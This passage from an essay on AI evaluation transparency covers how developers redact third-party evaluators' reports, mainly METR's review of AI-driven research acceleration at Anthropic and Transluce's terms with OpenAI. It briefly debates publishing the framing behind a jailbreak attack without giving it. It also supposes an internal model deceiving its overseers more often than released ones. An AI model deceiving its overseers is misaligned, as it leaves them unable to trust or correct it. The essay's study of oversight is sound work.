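The two arguments mostly concern different material, so they conflict less than they seem to. Evidence about how a company trains and monitors its models would seldom help anyone make a weapon, and the danger of misuse is no reason to hide how many questions an evaluator asked or how it graded the answers. The arguments do conflict over whether to publish the idea behind an attack. If Larkfield described its framing in general terms, researchers could look for a defence against the whole family of attacks, but a competent jailbreaker could probably rebuild the prompt in an afternoon. It seems reasonable to publish the description only after the main developers have a fix,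 and to share the prompt itself only with people who have agreed to protect it.

To allow replication, Larkfield could give the prompt to a second evaluator, which would rerun the test and publish only whether it got the same result. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer depend on Larkfield alone.

### How redaction works

An evaluator that has used a developer's private information usually can't publish on its own. It writes a draft, the developer marks what it wants removed, and the two negotiate. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes the procedure for METR's report on internal AI agents at four companies in early 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control.

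Some redactions are minor. When readers asked what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of it had affected the conclusions. In the four-company report, METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it.

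In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

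METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says Anthropic described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The deleted material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is directly relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

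Anthropic's reason for removing these passages is partly commercial and may also be about safety. A company that wants the whole industry to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive has urged, can argue that helping rivals go faster endangers everyone. The argument is coherent, but it would justify withholding nearly anything useful to a competitor, and the company profits from the secrecy whether or not the argument is right. Labelling each deletion with its reason wouldn't settle whether the argument is right, but it would show that Anthropic didn't remove these passages to keep them from terrorists.

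### Evidence that disappears without a black bar

A report can misinform readers even when it has no visible deletions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

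The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect that.

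Evidence can also be missing because the company never put it in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, found no specific redactions that METR had been asked to comment on. But the February report relied heavily on private tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A report can therefore show readers very little even if the company redacted nothing important from it.

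Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce controls the wording of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions. The terms also ban Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce's staff will examine at least one. If that model deceived its overseers more often than the released ones, the public report could be entirely accurate and still leave readers too optimistic.

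### Whether the right to disclose is enough

METR and Transluce both negotiated some protection against this. METR is allowed to say whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In November, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce is allowed to say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

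This right is worth having because, without it, readers of the November report might have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence. It also gives outsiders something specific to ask for. On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the information highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

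But readers who are told that evidence is missing still can't check the conclusion. This is a bigger problem here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but another expert might have read the same files differently, and the public has no way to find out. METR also said it was hard to describe some deletions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

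The right does little to deter a developer from removing evidence, either. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence knowing that METR could say so, and the main consequence has been some awkward letters and articles. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but considers them acceptable in exchange for the access. That is probably a fair view of the bargain in 2026, since Anthropic didn't have to let METR in. But a voluntary bargain is a weak basis for relying on evaluators if governments come to base decisions on their reports.

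A better remedy is to let someone with authority read the full version in confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving unredacted reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can press OpenAI to act, but it belongs to the organisation that controls the company, so its review can't replace an outside check.

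Byrne (2026) replied to White's letter the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December for his parliamentary committee. He pointed out that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from such a committee. This seems right for commercial secrets, because members of parliament don't build AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, but it could let them read the report in a locked room without handing over a copy. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress use a subpoena, which would not require the company's consent.

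Redactions made for commercial reasons could also expire on a set date. Anthropic's computing figures from October 2026 will probably be of little use to a competitor by the end of 2028, but researchers could still use them to check whether METR had judged the evidence well. An evaluator could write the expiry date into its contract before the work starts, and ask that any ban on discussing an internal model end when the developer releases that model.
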